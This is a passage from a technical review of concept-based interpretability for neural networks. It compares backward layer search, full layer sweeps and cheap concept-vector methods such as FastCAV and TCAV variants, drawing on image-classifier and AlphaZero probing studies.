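The near-perfect first row mostly follows from algebra. Averaging over images and averaging over positions can happen in either order, so averaging a SignalCAV vector from layer4.2 over its positions gives the vector for the last hidden layer, provided both come from the same images. Both then have the same product with the class weights. This would also hold for a network with random weights, so the row is not evidence about what training does.

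The perfect CelebA column is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of these tests used a network that predicts gender, with baldness, moustaches, lipstick and neckties as the concepts. All four are closely tied to gender, so it's not surprising that each shifts the score in the same direction at every layer.

ImageNet was the only dataset with more than two classes, so it is the closest to a network that predicts job titles. At layer3.4, the agreement under SignalCAV falls to 0.244, well below what a constant guess of 0.5 would achieve, so the two layers mostly indicate opposite effects. Aslam and colleagues suggest SVM vectors for such complex cases, but these reach only 0.443 at the same layer. The ImageNet test covered a single concept, stripes, in a few animal classes, so it shows that the stand-in can fail badly, but not how often.

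Distance from the output doesn't explain every failure. In DenseNet-121 on CelebA, agreement was 0.200 at the layer just before pooling but 0.999 one layer earlier. DenseNet applies a rectifier between the last layer and pooling, so the proof does not cover that layer, though this alone would not predict such a large drop. Inconsistency between layers is a wider problem for concept vectors, as *Explaining Explainability* (2024) points out.

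On CelebA, computing the score at the last hidden layer with the shortcut took between 12.5% and 31.9% less time than standard TCAV, depending on the network and on which layer it replaced. A likely reason for this modest reduction is that the shortcut removes only the evaluation images. The concept images still have to pass through the network, a step that the paper's complexity formulas leave out, and each concept still needs its 30 vectors. *E-TCAV* is a preprint and unfinished in places; one sentence on running times refers to "Fig. TODO".

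### Equal scores from different contents

Two layers can give the same TCAV score for a concept even if the concept is no longer decodable at the later one. Suppose the last hidden layer has merged "stethoscope" into "medical instrument". A vector trained there on stethoscopes and random photographs points toward medical instruments in general, and moving along it raises the physician score. Moving toward stethoscopes also raises the physician score at an earlier layer that still separates stethoscopes from syringes. The TCAV score is 1 at both layers, but stethoscopes can be distinguished from syringes only at the earlier one. To find out whether the concept is still decodable at the last hidden layer, a researcher has to compare the accuracy of concept classifiers at the two layers.

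A score of 0 or 1 also hides differences between images. A stethoscope might raise the physician score in most photographs but lower it when there is a dog in the picture, because the person is then more likely to be a vet. If a fifth of the physicians in the evaluation set posed with their dogs, the TCAV score at an early layer could be 0.8. By the last hidden layer, the network has already combined the two cues, and the TCAV score has to be 0 or 1.

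Fel and colleagues' decomposition recovers some of this variation. The product w·v is the same for every image, but the amount u of each concept varies, so the contribution u(w·v) can vary too. They group the images of a class by these contributions, and for "espresso" they find separate groups for latte art, the cup's handle and the coffee itself. Someone who inspects only the last hidden layer would learn more from these contributions than from a TCAV score. But if neural collapse has removed most of the variation within a class, the contributions will also be nearly equal across its images.

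Concepts with little influence raise another difficulty, which Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace to counting only the sign of each sensitivity. For a single image, they model the estimated sensitivity as a normal variable with mean μ, the true sensitivity, and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of images used to train the vector. The chance of a positive sign is then

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ/σ)

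where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If μ/σ is 0.05, this chance is 69% with 100 images and 94% with 1,000. If the concept is truly neutral, μ is zero and the chance stays at 50% however many images the researcher collects. At most layers, the sensitivities of different images can change sign separately. At the last hidden layer they are all equal, so the score for the whole class jumps between 0 and 1.

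Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with Φ(S/τ), where S is the sensitivity and τ is its standard error. An estimate half a standard error above zero then counts as 0.69 instead of 1, which under their assumptions is the probability that the true influence is positive. They also advise training one vector on all available images, since splitting the images among several vectors makes each one noisier. With their correction, a score from the last hidden layer would better reflect its uncertainty, but every image would still contribute the same value, because S and τ don't vary between images at that layer.

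### When concept vectors become cheap

The argument that inspecting only the last hidden layer saves computation and memory depends largely on how a researcher computes the concept vector. FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, takes the average activations of the concept images, subtracts the average over all images, and scales the result to length one. The resulting vector has the same direction as SignalCAV's. FastCAV needs only one pass over the images, and a program can keep running averages instead of storing every image's activations. Even after the first stage of a ResNet-50, each average takes up only 3.2 MB.

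Schmalwasser and colleagues timed FastCAV and SVMs on a ResNet-50 at five points, from the first convolution to the end of the fourth stage. In their main comparison, a FastCAV vector took 1.1 seconds on average and an SVM vector took 135.4 seconds. After the fourth stage, the times were 0.3 and 13.8 seconds. Computing FastCAV vectors at all five points therefore took about 5.5 seconds, less than half the time needed for one SVM vector after the fourth stage. With 500 random batches, five layers would take about 46 minutes with FastCAV and almost four days with SVMs. The absolute times depend heavily on the setup. In a smaller rerun in the same paper, they were 0.016 and 2.9 seconds, but FastCAV was still much faster.

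A classifier still trains fastest on the last hidden layer. If training time is proportional to the number of activations, even an SVM would need only about 0.3 seconds for the layer's 2,048 activations. But saving a few seconds per concept is a poor reason to skip the earlier layers. A researcher who doesn't need position information could also average each channel, as Alain and Bengio did for their probes, which would leave 256 numbers per image after the first stage.

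FastCAV takes less compute than the SVMs and was about as accurate, classifying 89% of held-out images correctly over the five layers of the ResNet-50, compared with 87% for the SVMs. But at one layer of a vision transformer, a different type of image network, an SVM reached 95% on one concept and FastCAV only 55%. The two methods differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases. A low FastCAV accuracy is therefore worth checking with a second kind of linear probe before anyone reports the concept as missing.

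The same experiments offer some support for looking late in the network. They tested 48 patterns, such as "striped" and "polka-dotted", and after the fourth stage both methods reached an accuracy of 98%, well above their averages over all five layers. However, the negatives were random ImageNet photographs, so a direction that only detects close-up pictures of surfaces might do almost as well. A second experiment gave evidence against looking only at late layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, tested texture concepts after every pass through the data, and found that the early and middle stages were more likely to learn textures than the later ones. When they ranked the concepts by accuracy over the whole of training, "wave" came first in the first stage and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. The fall in rank doesn't prove that "wave"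 became undecodable, since other textures may have overtaken it. But a researcher who inspected only the last stage would have misjudged how prominent "wave" was in the first.

Even with FastCAV, a researcher computing TCAV scores at an earlier layer still has to run every evaluation image through the network and obtain its gradient. FastCAV is also a linear method, so it cannot find a concept that the layer encodes only nonlinearly. Finding such a concept requires a more powerful probe, such as a network-shaped classifier. After the first stage of a ResNet-50, using that classifier means retraining 23.3 million weights for every concept.

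## The case for searching backward from the output

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili agree that later layers are easier to inspect, but the concept is not guaranteed to still be there. The network may have replaced it with a combination of concepts that is more useful for its task. For example, a later layer may represent "medical instrument" but no longer "stethoscope". They therefore start at the last layer and work back toward the input until a concept classifier is accurate or no layers remain.

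If all goes well, this backward search finds the layer closest to the class scores from which the network could still extract the concept. The researcher then doesn't have to train classifiers on layers nearer the input, which would take more compute.

### The procedure

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili describe the search in a few sentences. As before, f is the part of the network up to the inspected layer and g is the part after it. Written out in full, with the last hidden layer as the first one to inspect, the procedure is:

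1. Freeze f and record the activations it produces for the positive and negative images of the concept.
2. Copy g together with its trained weights.
3. Replace the copy's class scores with a single output for the concept, present or absent.
4. Retrain the copy on the recorded activations.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out images.
6. If the accuracy is good, stop and use this layer. Otherwise move one layer toward the input and return to step 1. If no layer remains, stop without a result.

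The layer that a backward search selects can depend on what counts as "good" accuracy, which is left undefined. Suppose the accuracy is 62% at the last hidden layer and 74%, 86% and 95% at the next three layers back. A researcher who requires 70% stops at the second test, and one who requires 90% stops at the fourth. It is safer to fix the threshold before the first test, because a researcher may otherwise settle for the accuracy of a convenient layer.

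### Why the classifier copies the rest of the network

Giving the classifier the same limits as the rest of the network lets a researcher learn from a failed test. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili argue that if a classifier with these limits cannot detect the concept, the later layers cannot be using it either. A linear probe doesn't support this inference, because the later layers may well extract a concept that a weighted sum misses. A classifier much more powerful than the later layers may instead find concepts that the network itself cannot extract.

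They expect linear probes to fail at both ends of the network, because the features in early layers are often not abstract enough for a flat boundary to separate a concept, and later layers fuse concepts into higher-level ones. They concede that a simple concept such as colour would need a much smaller classifier than a copy of g, but they see no harm in the copy's size because it is already trained.

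Pimentel and colleagues call their matching rule for language models the architectural bottleneck principle, and propose it to resolve a dispute about how complex probes should be. Some researchers want linear probes, some want probes complex enough to extract everything a layer contains, and others want the simplest probe that still performs well. If the researcher wants to know what a particular component could extract, the rule is to use a probe that copies that component's architecture.

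A probe's shape affects how much it can extract. One probe copies an attention head, the part of a language model that compares words with one another, and has two separate weight matrices. Forcing the two matrices to be equal, a restriction inspired by earlier probes, reduced the best result for English from 28 bits of grammatical structure to 23. The restricted probe had only slightly less freedom than the real attention head, but it missed about a sixth of what the head could have extracted.

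Pimentel and colleagues copy a single component and start it from random weights, whereas Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili copy everything after the inspected layer and start from the trained weights. A backward search begins at the last hidden layer, where a network-shaped classifier is a linear probe, so the classifier's shape matters only from the second test onward.

### Why the best accuracy cannot rise toward the output

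Stopping at the first success makes sense only if success at one layer implies something about the others, as it does for network-shaped classifiers. Let zₖ be the activations at layer k, counting from the input. Then zₖ₊₁ = T(zₖ), where T is layer k+1 with its original weights. Let Gₖ be the family of all classifiers with the structure of the network after layer k, whatever their weights, and let Aₖ be the best accuracy any of them can reach.

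Take any classifier q that works from layer k+1. Put the original layer in front of it, which gives

q(T(zₖ))

This combination works from layer k and has the structure of everything after layer k, so it belongs to Gₖ. It also gives every image the same answer as q did. The best classifier at layer k must be at least as accurate as this one, so

Aₖ ≥ Aₖ₊₁

Applying the same step at every layer gives A₁ ≥ A₂ ≥ A₃ and so on to the last hidden layer. The argument also works for usable information, since Xu and colleagues prove that adding classifiers to a family never raises the lowest loss it can reach. Here the family at layer k contains everything available at layer k+1, plus all the classifiers that use other weights in the extra layer. (In a residual network, the argument applies between the ends of whole blocks.)

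For any accuracy threshold, the layers that meet it therefore form an unbroken run starting at the input. A search backward from the output reaches the last layer of this run first, and every earlier layer also meets the threshold.

The proof fails for linear probes because putting a layer with a rectifier in front of one gives a nonlinear classifier, which is outside the family. The small exclusive-or network from earlier shows the difference if its second layer is a single rectified unit and its third is a single unit whose output is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

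| Inspected layer | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by a network-shaped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| First layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second layer | 0 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Third layer | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

The network-shaped column never rises toward the output, while the linear column rises, falls and rises again. At the second layer, the concept corresponds to the middle count. A single unit can only respond more strongly or more weakly as the count grows, so the remaining layers can't pick out the middle count, even though the second layer still contains the full bit of information. The backward search would show a loss at this layer, which accurately describes what the rest of this network can extract.

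Linear probes show the same irregularity in trained image networks. Kim and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear classifiers for objects and other complex concepts increased toward the output, while accuracy for colours was high throughout. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that linear probes decoded one concept, a boundary between fine and coarse detail, best from intermediate layers and comparatively poorly from the earliest and latest ones. In the same experiments, accuracy for snakes rose all the way to the output, possibly because the snake images came from classes the networks had learned to recognise. A backward search with linear probes would stop near the output for snakes, and success there would not show how well the probes perform on earlier layers.

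A more powerful probe doesn't restore the guarantee if it has the same size at every layer. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) measures usable information with a separate neural network and notes that later layers can still increase it. The attention-head probe, which is also the same size at every layer, extracted the most information from the middle layers of three language models. The guarantee requires a classifier that gains one layer with each step back, which also makes the search computationally demanding.

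### When training misses the best classifier

The proof is about the best possible classifier, but researchers have only the one that training produced. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that with neural networks, researchers cannot necessarily find the best member of the family, so they train a model and estimate its loss on held-out data. Measured accuracy can therefore rise from layer to layer toward the output even where the best achievable accuracy does not.

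In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on about 645,000 images from 500 ImageNet classes, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. They then froze its first few layers, gave the remaining layers random weights, and retrained those layers on the same images and classes. A solution as good as the original existed, because the discarded weights would have restored the original network.

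When Yosinski and colleagues froze the first one or two copied layers and retrained the later ones, the network was as accurate as the original. Accuracy dropped when they froze three to six layers, most at four and five, and had almost recovered at six and seven. They conclude that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during joint training in a way that the later layers could not relearn alone, which they call fragile co-adaptation. The drop disappeared when the copied layers could also change.

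A backward search freezes the network at such points, but its classifier starts from the trained weights. On the original task, it would have nothing to relearn. For a new concept, the trained weights are only a starting point, and Yosinski and colleagues did not test whether starting from them prevents the problem.

In "How transferable are features in deep neural networks?", Yosinski et al. froze the early layers of a trained network and retrained the later ones from random weights on a different set of 500 classes. Freezing three to five layers hurt performance mainly because it broke the co-adaptation between the frozen layers and the layers after them. Freezing six or seven hurt mainly because the frozen features had specialised in the original classes. This specialisation is a good reason to step back from the output, but the loss of co-adaptation means that a failure in the middle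 of the network may come from the training procedure rather than the activations.

Small concept sets cause a further problem. Yosinski and colleagues warn that retraining many weights on few images can lead to overfitting, and a researcher may have 60 images where they had 645,000. Xu and colleagues derive a limit on how far the usable information estimated from N images can be from the true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is no larger than

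4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

where R measures how easily the family can fit random noise and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. Take 60 images, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, which means that the classifier never gives the true answer a probability below 37%. The second term alone is then about 0.91 bits, and a yes-or-no concept has at most 1 bit to find. R comes on top, and it can only grow as the classifier gains layers. The real error may be much smaller than this worst case, but with 60 images the formula guarantees almost nothing.

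The proof suggests a way to reduce both problems. At each step back, a researcher could take the classifier that just failed at layer k+1, put the original layer k+1 in front of it, and continue training from there instead of starting from the network's own weights. The new classifier starts with the same accuracy as the previous one. If the researcher keeps whichever version does best on a separate validation set, a step back should not lower the accuracy by more than sampling noise.

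### What the search costs

ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, which need roughly the same amount of arithmetic per image. Count one unit of cost for each block that a classifier retrains. A test at the last hidden layer retrains only a linear map and costs almost nothing. If it fails, the next test retrains the last block for 1 unit, the one after that retrains two blocks for 2 units, and so on. A search that succeeds at step s costs

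1 + 2 + … + s = s(s + 1)/2

A search that succeeds at the fourth step takes 10 units. Training a classifier at all 16 positions takes 136, as does a search that never succeeds. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any of the 16 steps, it takes 51 units on average, a little over a third of 136.

Because the successful layers form an unbroken run, the researcher can also use a faster method, bisection. The researcher tests the middle of the network first, then continues among the positions nearer the output if the test succeeds, or nearer the input if it fails. Each test halves the range, so it takes at most five trainings to find which of the 16 positions is the successful one nearest the output, or to find that none works. The table compares the total training required when the first bisection test retrains eight blocks.

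| Latest position where the concept is decodable | Backward search | Bisection |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last block | 1 unit | 15 units |
| Four blocks from the end | 10 units | 17 units |
| Eight blocks from the end | 36 units | 25 units |
| Twelve blocks from the end | 78 units | 41 units |
| At the network's first block, or nowhere | 136 units | 65 units |

Bisection starts with classifiers that take a lot of compute, so searching backward is more efficient when the concept survives until late in the network. The backward search takes less compute than bisection if it succeeds within six steps, and more if it needs seven or more. It is therefore the better choice for a researcher who expects the concept to survive well into the later layers.

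Bisection also depends more on each result being correct. If training misses the best classifier in the middle of the network, where Yosinski and colleagues saw the largest losses, bisection discards the whole later half. A backward search that wrongly fails at one layer moves on to the layer before it.

These figures are calculated as if every retrained block took the same amount of compute. Memory use also varies by layer, since most of the weights are near the output and the largest activations are near the input. The number of passes through the concept images may differ between layers too.

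### Experiments on digits and captions

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili built datasets in which they knew in advance how a concept was related to each class. The first consists of the captioned images of dogs and cats, with the words in white letters at random angles and sizes. They made one version with matching captions and another with a random word as the caption. For the concept images, they scrambled the pixels of a photograph before adding the caption, so that only the caption could identify the concept.

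A longer version of the paper adds an experiment with coloured handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits has its own pair of colours, chosen so that no flat boundary can separate one pair from another. The concept is one of these pairs, such as the particular blue and red used for the digit 1. All these experiments use an AlexNet.

Once the concept classifier is ready, they run a set of unlabelled images through both it and the original network. For each image this gives a probability C for the concept and a probability T for the class. They score four possible relations:

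- **Necessary:** every image the network puts in the class has the concept.
- **Sufficient:** every image with the concept goes into the class.
- **Negative necessary:** no image has both.
- **Negative sufficient:** every image has at least one of the two.

For "necessary", a counterexample is an image with a high T and a low C. At a threshold t, let P be the share of images with T > t that also have C > 1 − t, and let R be the share of images with C < 1 − t that also have T < t. The two combine into

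F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The score is the area under the F1 curve as t goes from 0 to 1. The other three scores come from the same formula after swapping C and T or replacing C with 1 − C.

If C and T are independent and every probability between 0 and 1 is equally common, the score is provably 0.5, so 0.5 means no relation in that case. But trained classifiers usually give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the score that means no relation then depends on how common the concept and the class are. If 90% of the images have the concept and 10% belong to the class, P, R and the score are all 0.9 even when the concept and the class are unrelated.

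At the third layer, the colours of the digit 1 scored 0.86 as necessary for the class "1" and 0.93 as negative necessary for the class "0". If the ten digits and the ten colour pairs were equally common in the test images, confident but unrelated outputs would score 0.18 on the first relation and 0.90 on the second. The 0.86 is therefore strong evidence that the network had linked the colours to the digit, but the 0.93 is barely above chance.

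The caption results don't have this problem if the test images are split evenly between the two classes and between the two captions, since the neutral value is then 0.5. With matching captions, the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as necessary for the class "dog". With random captions, there was no tangible relation. The test was run at the fifth layer according to the text, but at the last hidden layer according to the figure's caption, and these are different layers in a standard AlexNet.

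They also compared their scores with the derivatives behind TCAV. The caption "cat" never appeared on a dog during training, so adding it should count against the class "dog". At the fifth layer, however, moving the activations toward the caption raised the dog score for every test image, whether the classifier was linear or network-shaped. Their negative necessary score for the caption "cat" and the class "dog" was 0.96.

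The main evidence for choosing network-shaped classifiers is still the comparison with a linear classifier at the third layer. That test had two designed relations, one negative necessary (0.78) and one negative sufficient (0.89), and only the copy of the network detected them.

Shape may not be the whole explanation, though, because the copy also inherited weights from a network that had learned to use the captions to tell dogs from cats. A linear classifier starts without those weights. Testing a copy with random starting weights would separate the effect of shape from that of the inherited weights. The scrambled concept images are another possible problem, because retraining on them never teaches the copy to ignore real animals. If the copy still responded to cats themselves, both designed relations would score well even if the caption contributed nothing.

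None of these experiments tests the backward search, since each examines a single layer. Both the conference paper and the longer version mention the search only in the discussion section, and the abstract of Nokhbeh Zaeem's master's thesis on the same method does not mention it. The conference paper treats failure all the way to the first layer as a guarantee that the concept is too hard for the network, while the longer version treats it only as an indication.

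The merged animals in the Places365 network don't fill this gap, because that evidence comes only from the last hidden layer. The network with random captions would be a good test case. Its task doesn't require the caption, so the caption might well stop being decodable before the output. Training a classifier at every layer would show where that happens, and whether a backward search stops at the same layer.

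### How the search can stop too soon

The search stops at the first layer that passes, so a misleading pass ends it too early. This can happen at the first layer tested if the concept has merged with related ones there. For example, if a stethoscope classifier passes by detecting medical instruments in general, the researcher never tests the earlier layer where stethoscopes and syringes are still separate. Including negative examples such as syringes prevents this, provided the held-out images in step 5 also include them.

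Repeated testing can also stop the search by luck. Suppose the concept is not decodable anywhere, and each test has a 5% chance of passing anyway. With 16 independent tests, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

If the concept really becomes decodable at the fourth test, there is a 14% chance that one of the three earlier tests ends the search too soon. In practice the tests are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and the researcher usually reuses the same held-out images. False positives therefore tend to occur together, which makes the overall chance of getting one lower than 56%.

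A simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of possible tests. For 16 tests, each one may pass by luck only 0.3% of the time, which keeps the chance of any lucky pass below 5%. With 20 held-out images, half of them positive, the classifier must then get 17 right, rather than the 15 that would be enough for a single test. Alternatively, the researcher can set aside a second group of images and use it only to confirm the layer where the search stopped.

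A stricter threshold makes the search more likely to pass over a layer that holds the concept. If a test detects a decodable concept 80% of the time, the search misses the right layer one time in five. The concept remains decodable at every layer nearer the input, so the search will probably succeed one or two steps later. The researcher then ends up with a larger classifier and concludes that the network loses the concept slightly earlier than it does.

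## The case for measuring every layer or combining several

A backward search finds the layer nearest the output where a concept is still decodable, but the concept may be clearest at an earlier layer, and the network may have formed it earlier too. To check, a researcher needs a layer sweep, which means training a concept classifier at every layer and comparing the results.

Suppose linear probes for "stethoscope" reach these accuracies on held-out images at the eight blocks of a small network:

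| Block, from input to output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 58% | 79% | 88% | 93% | 94% | 91% | 76% |

A backward search with a threshold of 75% stops at block 8 after a single test. The sweep shows that the same kind of probe does much better at block 6, so a concept vector from that block would separate the images more cleanly. It also shows that the largest gain comes at block 3, which may be where the network forms the concept.

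Looking for the clearest layer only makes sense with a classifier that doesn't grow from layer to layer, such as a linear probe, whose accuracy can peak at any layer. If the classifier can reproduce all the later layers of the network, its best possible accuracy never falls as you move toward the input, so no layer can beat the first.

### What a sweep costs

A network has to compute all its layers to classify an image, so one pass per image supplies the activations for every layer. Storing them is harder. The outputs of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 add up to about 5.5 million numbers per photograph, or 221 GB for 10,000 photographs. Averaging each channel over its positions leaves 15,104 numbers per photograph and reduces the total to 604 MB, but it could make a concept that depends on spatial arrangement seem weaker in the earlier layers than it is.

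Linear probes on these averages train quickly, whereas network-shaped classifiers at all 16 positions would require retraining 136 blocks. *FastCAV* and *E-TCAV* both recommend computing concept vectors from differences of average activations, which requires no optimisation and so takes even less computation. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compares this approach with two trained linear probes across the layers of a network that recognises individual animals. The two trained probes agreed closely at every layer. The difference of averages recovered the concepts substantially less well, and its best score for the animal's sex at any layer was 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A sweep that relies only on differences of averages could therefore understate a concept at every layer.

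### Sweeps of image classifiers

Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers for colours, textures, objects and groups of people in GoogLeNet (the InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues examined) and its successor, Inception-v3. None of these concepts was a class the networks had learned to predict. They held out a quarter of the images and measured accuracy on them at each layer.

As described earlier, accuracy in these tests was high for colours at every layer tested, while accuracy for objects rose in later layers. Colours were decodable early because the input already consists of colour values. They may have stayed decodable because some classes depend on them, since Kim and colleagues also found that "red" mattered for predicting fire engines. A backward search would probably have stopped at or near the last layer for both colours and objects, and missed this difference.

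Kim and colleagues describe these accuracies as a lower bound for where the network learns a concept. Because the classifiers are linear, the network may have learned "dog" some layers before the curve for "dog" rises.

TCAV scores also changed from layer to layer. Stripes influenced the prediction "zebra" in GoogLeNet's earlier layers, whereas the influence of a concept for race on "ping-pong ball" grew toward the output. At one layer, some concept vectors for "dotted" gave high scores for zebras. Kim and colleagues discarded these vectors because retraining them with other random images gave inconsistent scores. Someone who inspected only that layer, with a single vector, might have concluded that the network associates zebras with dots.

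A sweep creates a related problem, because the highest measured accuracy is often partly due to luck. Suppose ten layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher tests each with 20 held-out images. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 93%. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to coincide, which makes the exaggeration smaller. As in a backward search, the researcher can avoid the problem by testing only the chosen layer on a second set of held-out images.

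The most accurate layer is also not always the most useful. In the animal study, the researchers chose layer 9 for all their main analyses because altering its activations along a concept vector gave the best balance between a strong effect and little damage to the network's performance.

### Sweeps of game-playing networks

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learns board games by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses these suggestions to look ahead. Board games are convenient for layer sweeps because a program can accurately label many positions for a concept such as "in check".

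*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested for a wide range of concepts from conventional chess programs, from the existence of a passed pawn to an evaluation of the whole position. It trained sparse linear probes, which use only some of the activations, at every block of the network and at many points during training. Its "what-when-where plots" show how accurately each concept can be predicted at each block and training stage.

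Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the input board. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes relevant information. Since the input already determines every concept, the gain is in usable information. Many concepts emerged at about the same early point in training, and a second training run gave very similar results. The locations a sweep finds for concepts are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of random starting weights, at least for this network.

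Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, ran a similar sweep on an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. The concepts were nine patterns that players learn to recognise. In a "bridge", for instance, two pieces are separated by two empty cells, and if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

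For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards with and without it, and trained linear probes on the input and each of the network's eight layers at 21 points in training. In the short-term boards, the pattern was connected to the edges, so using it correctly won the game. In the long-term boards, it was not connected to the edges, and was useful but not decisive.

As a control, Lovering and colleagues rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and trained a second set of probes on the results. The rearranged boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. A linear probe on the raw board should do equally well on either version, because rearranging its weights in the same way undoes the shuffle. At later layers, any difference in accuracy reflects how the trained network processes real positions. At the most accurate layer for each concept, the probes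 beat the control by a clear margin for short-term concepts and a slightly smaller one for long-term concepts. The margin was smaller for two patterns that mark cells not worth filling.

Long-term concepts were easiest to decode in the middle layers, and short-term concepts in the final ones. The same was true in smaller agents with two and four layers. A backward search with a low threshold would have found the long-term concepts near the output instead of in the middle layers, where they were easiest to decode.

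Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may depend on more of the board and so take more layers to compute, or that they may sit near the output because they directly determine the next move. A simpler possibility is that the late probes detected who was winning rather than the short-term pattern. If moving the pieces of a pattern also broke the chain to the edges, the boards with the pattern were winning positions and those without it often weren't. The network has to estimate who is winning, so its last layers could separate the two sets of boards without representing the pattern.

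The chess results seem to fit the same division. Lovering and colleagues read McGrath and colleagues' plots as showing "in check", a short-term concept, most clearly in later blocks, and "material imbalance", a long-term one, mostly in earlier blocks. The two concepts also differ in complexity. In its simplest form, material imbalance is the difference in value between the two sides' pieces, a weighted sum that a linear probe could compute from the board itself. Whether a king is in check depends on the pieces' relative positions, which a weighted sum of single pieces cannot express. The order in chess may therefore reflect complexity rather than planning, much like the order of colours and objects in photographs.

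The Hex sweep took little computation. For the main agent, encoding the boards took 216 minutes on one graphics card and the probes took another 146 minutes, covering nine concepts and three random seeds. A researcher can therefore measure every layer of this network, with a control and at many stages of training, in about six hours. The network is small and has no convolutional layers, so these times don't carry over to a ResNet-50.

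### Choosing a layer by rule

After measuring every layer, someone still has to decide which one to use. Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, propose a method that chooses a layer automatically for each concept, based on how informative the layer's activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. They report that extensive experiments on different networks and datasets support the method.

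The small exclusive-or network from earlier shows why a rule might need both criteria. Its input and first two layers hold equal information about the concept, so mutual information alone could not decide between them. Regularity means roughly that images with the concept form a pattern simple enough for a probe to learn. A regularity criterion would favour the first layer, because it is the only one of the three in which a linear probe can detect the concept.

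Regularity alone is not enough either. The third layer of the same network has a very simple arrangement, with only two possible values, but it has lost most of the information about the concept.

A fair test compares any such rule with a complete sweep of the layers on held-out images. If the best layer reaches 94% accuracy and the rule selects one with 92%, the loss is two percentage points. That may be acceptable when the aim is to detect the concept. But a small gap in accuracy is weak evidence that the rule found the layer where the network formed the concept, because two layers with similar accuracies can be far apart.

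### When layers give conflicting answers

High accuracy at every layer doesn't mean that the concept vectors all describe the same thing. *Explaining Explainability* gives an exact condition for two vectors to be consistent. Let T be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every image,

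T(a₁ + v₁) = T(a₁) + v₂

Adding the concept at the earlier layer then has exactly the same effect as adding it at the later one. The researchers prove that this is possible only if T is a linear map plus a constant and, optionally, a function that repeats with every step of v₁. Ordinary layers rarely meet this condition. For example, if the input to a single rectifier increases by 2, the output doesn't change when the input starts at −5, rises by 1 when it starts at −1, and rises by 2 when it starts at 3, so no single v₂ matches all three cases. Average pooling meets the condition, which is why the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 and its last hidden layer can give identical TCAV scores.

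The researchers then measured how inconsistent real vectors are, using the concept "striped" near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The separately trained vectors were more consistent than random ones, but still had a clear error. Optimising the later vector to match the earlier one still left some error. They suggest that vectors at different layers represent different components of the same concept.

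Such differences can reverse a conclusion. One experiment used a network trained on artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, where linear probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. A cross is not a square, so the positive result is probably the misleading one. In the ResNet-50, probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at all the layers tested. Stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but these classes seemed insensitive to stripes at earlier layers.

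To find out how common this is, the researchers counted the share p of layers whose TCAV score lies above the average score for random vectors, and computed

consistency = |2p − 1|

The result is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, choosing sides at random would give 0.375 on average. The mean was 0.841 for the artificial images and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases. But in 23% of cases for the artificial images and 14% for ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the majority. The researchers recommend creating concept vectors for several layers, and name six published papers that would have benefited from checking this consistency.

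Averaging conflicting scores from different layers into a single score for the whole network can hide the conflict. If one layer gives 0.9 and another 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as for a concept with no consistent influence in any layer.

Merging the vectors is harder to judge. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes at the earlier layer affect the later one for image x, and let ∇h₂ be the gradient of the class score at the later layer. By the chain rule, the sensitivities at the two layers are

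S₁(x) = ∇h₂·(J(x)v₁) and S₂(x) = ∇h₂·v₂

Both expressions contain the same gradient, so they can differ only because J(x)v₁ and v₂ point in different directions. Either the vectors are noisy because they come from few images, or they describe different changes to the activations. Combining them may make the result more accurate if the problem is noise, but if they describe different changes, the merged vector doesn't represent the change at either layer.

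A researcher can test whether noise explains the differences between layers by training several vectors at each layer on fresh images. If the scores vary as much within a layer as between layers, noise is enough to explain the differences. If each layer's score is stable but the layers disagree, combining the scores only hides the disagreement. A method that trains the vectors to agree doesn't help answer the question, because the training itself produces the agreement.

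### Where a concept forms and where it is only carried

Choosing the most accurate layer has a further weakness in networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a is the input and F is what the block computes, the output is

a′ = a + F(a)

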